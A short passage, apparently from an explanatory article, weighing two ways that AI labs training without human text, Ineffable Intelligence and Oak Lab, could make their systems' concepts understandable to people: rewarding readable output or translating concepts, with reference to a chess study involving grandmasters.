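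Ineffable Intelligence plans not to pretrain on human text, which rules out the first option. The company could reward readable output only if its system had something to communicate to people and a person or program judged whether the output was clear. Those judgements would bring human data back into training.

Translation keeps training free of human data, but it can leave out many concepts. In the chess study, most of the candidate concepts were never shown to the grandmasters. Translations would also go out of date if the agent kept learning, as Oak Lab's is meant to.
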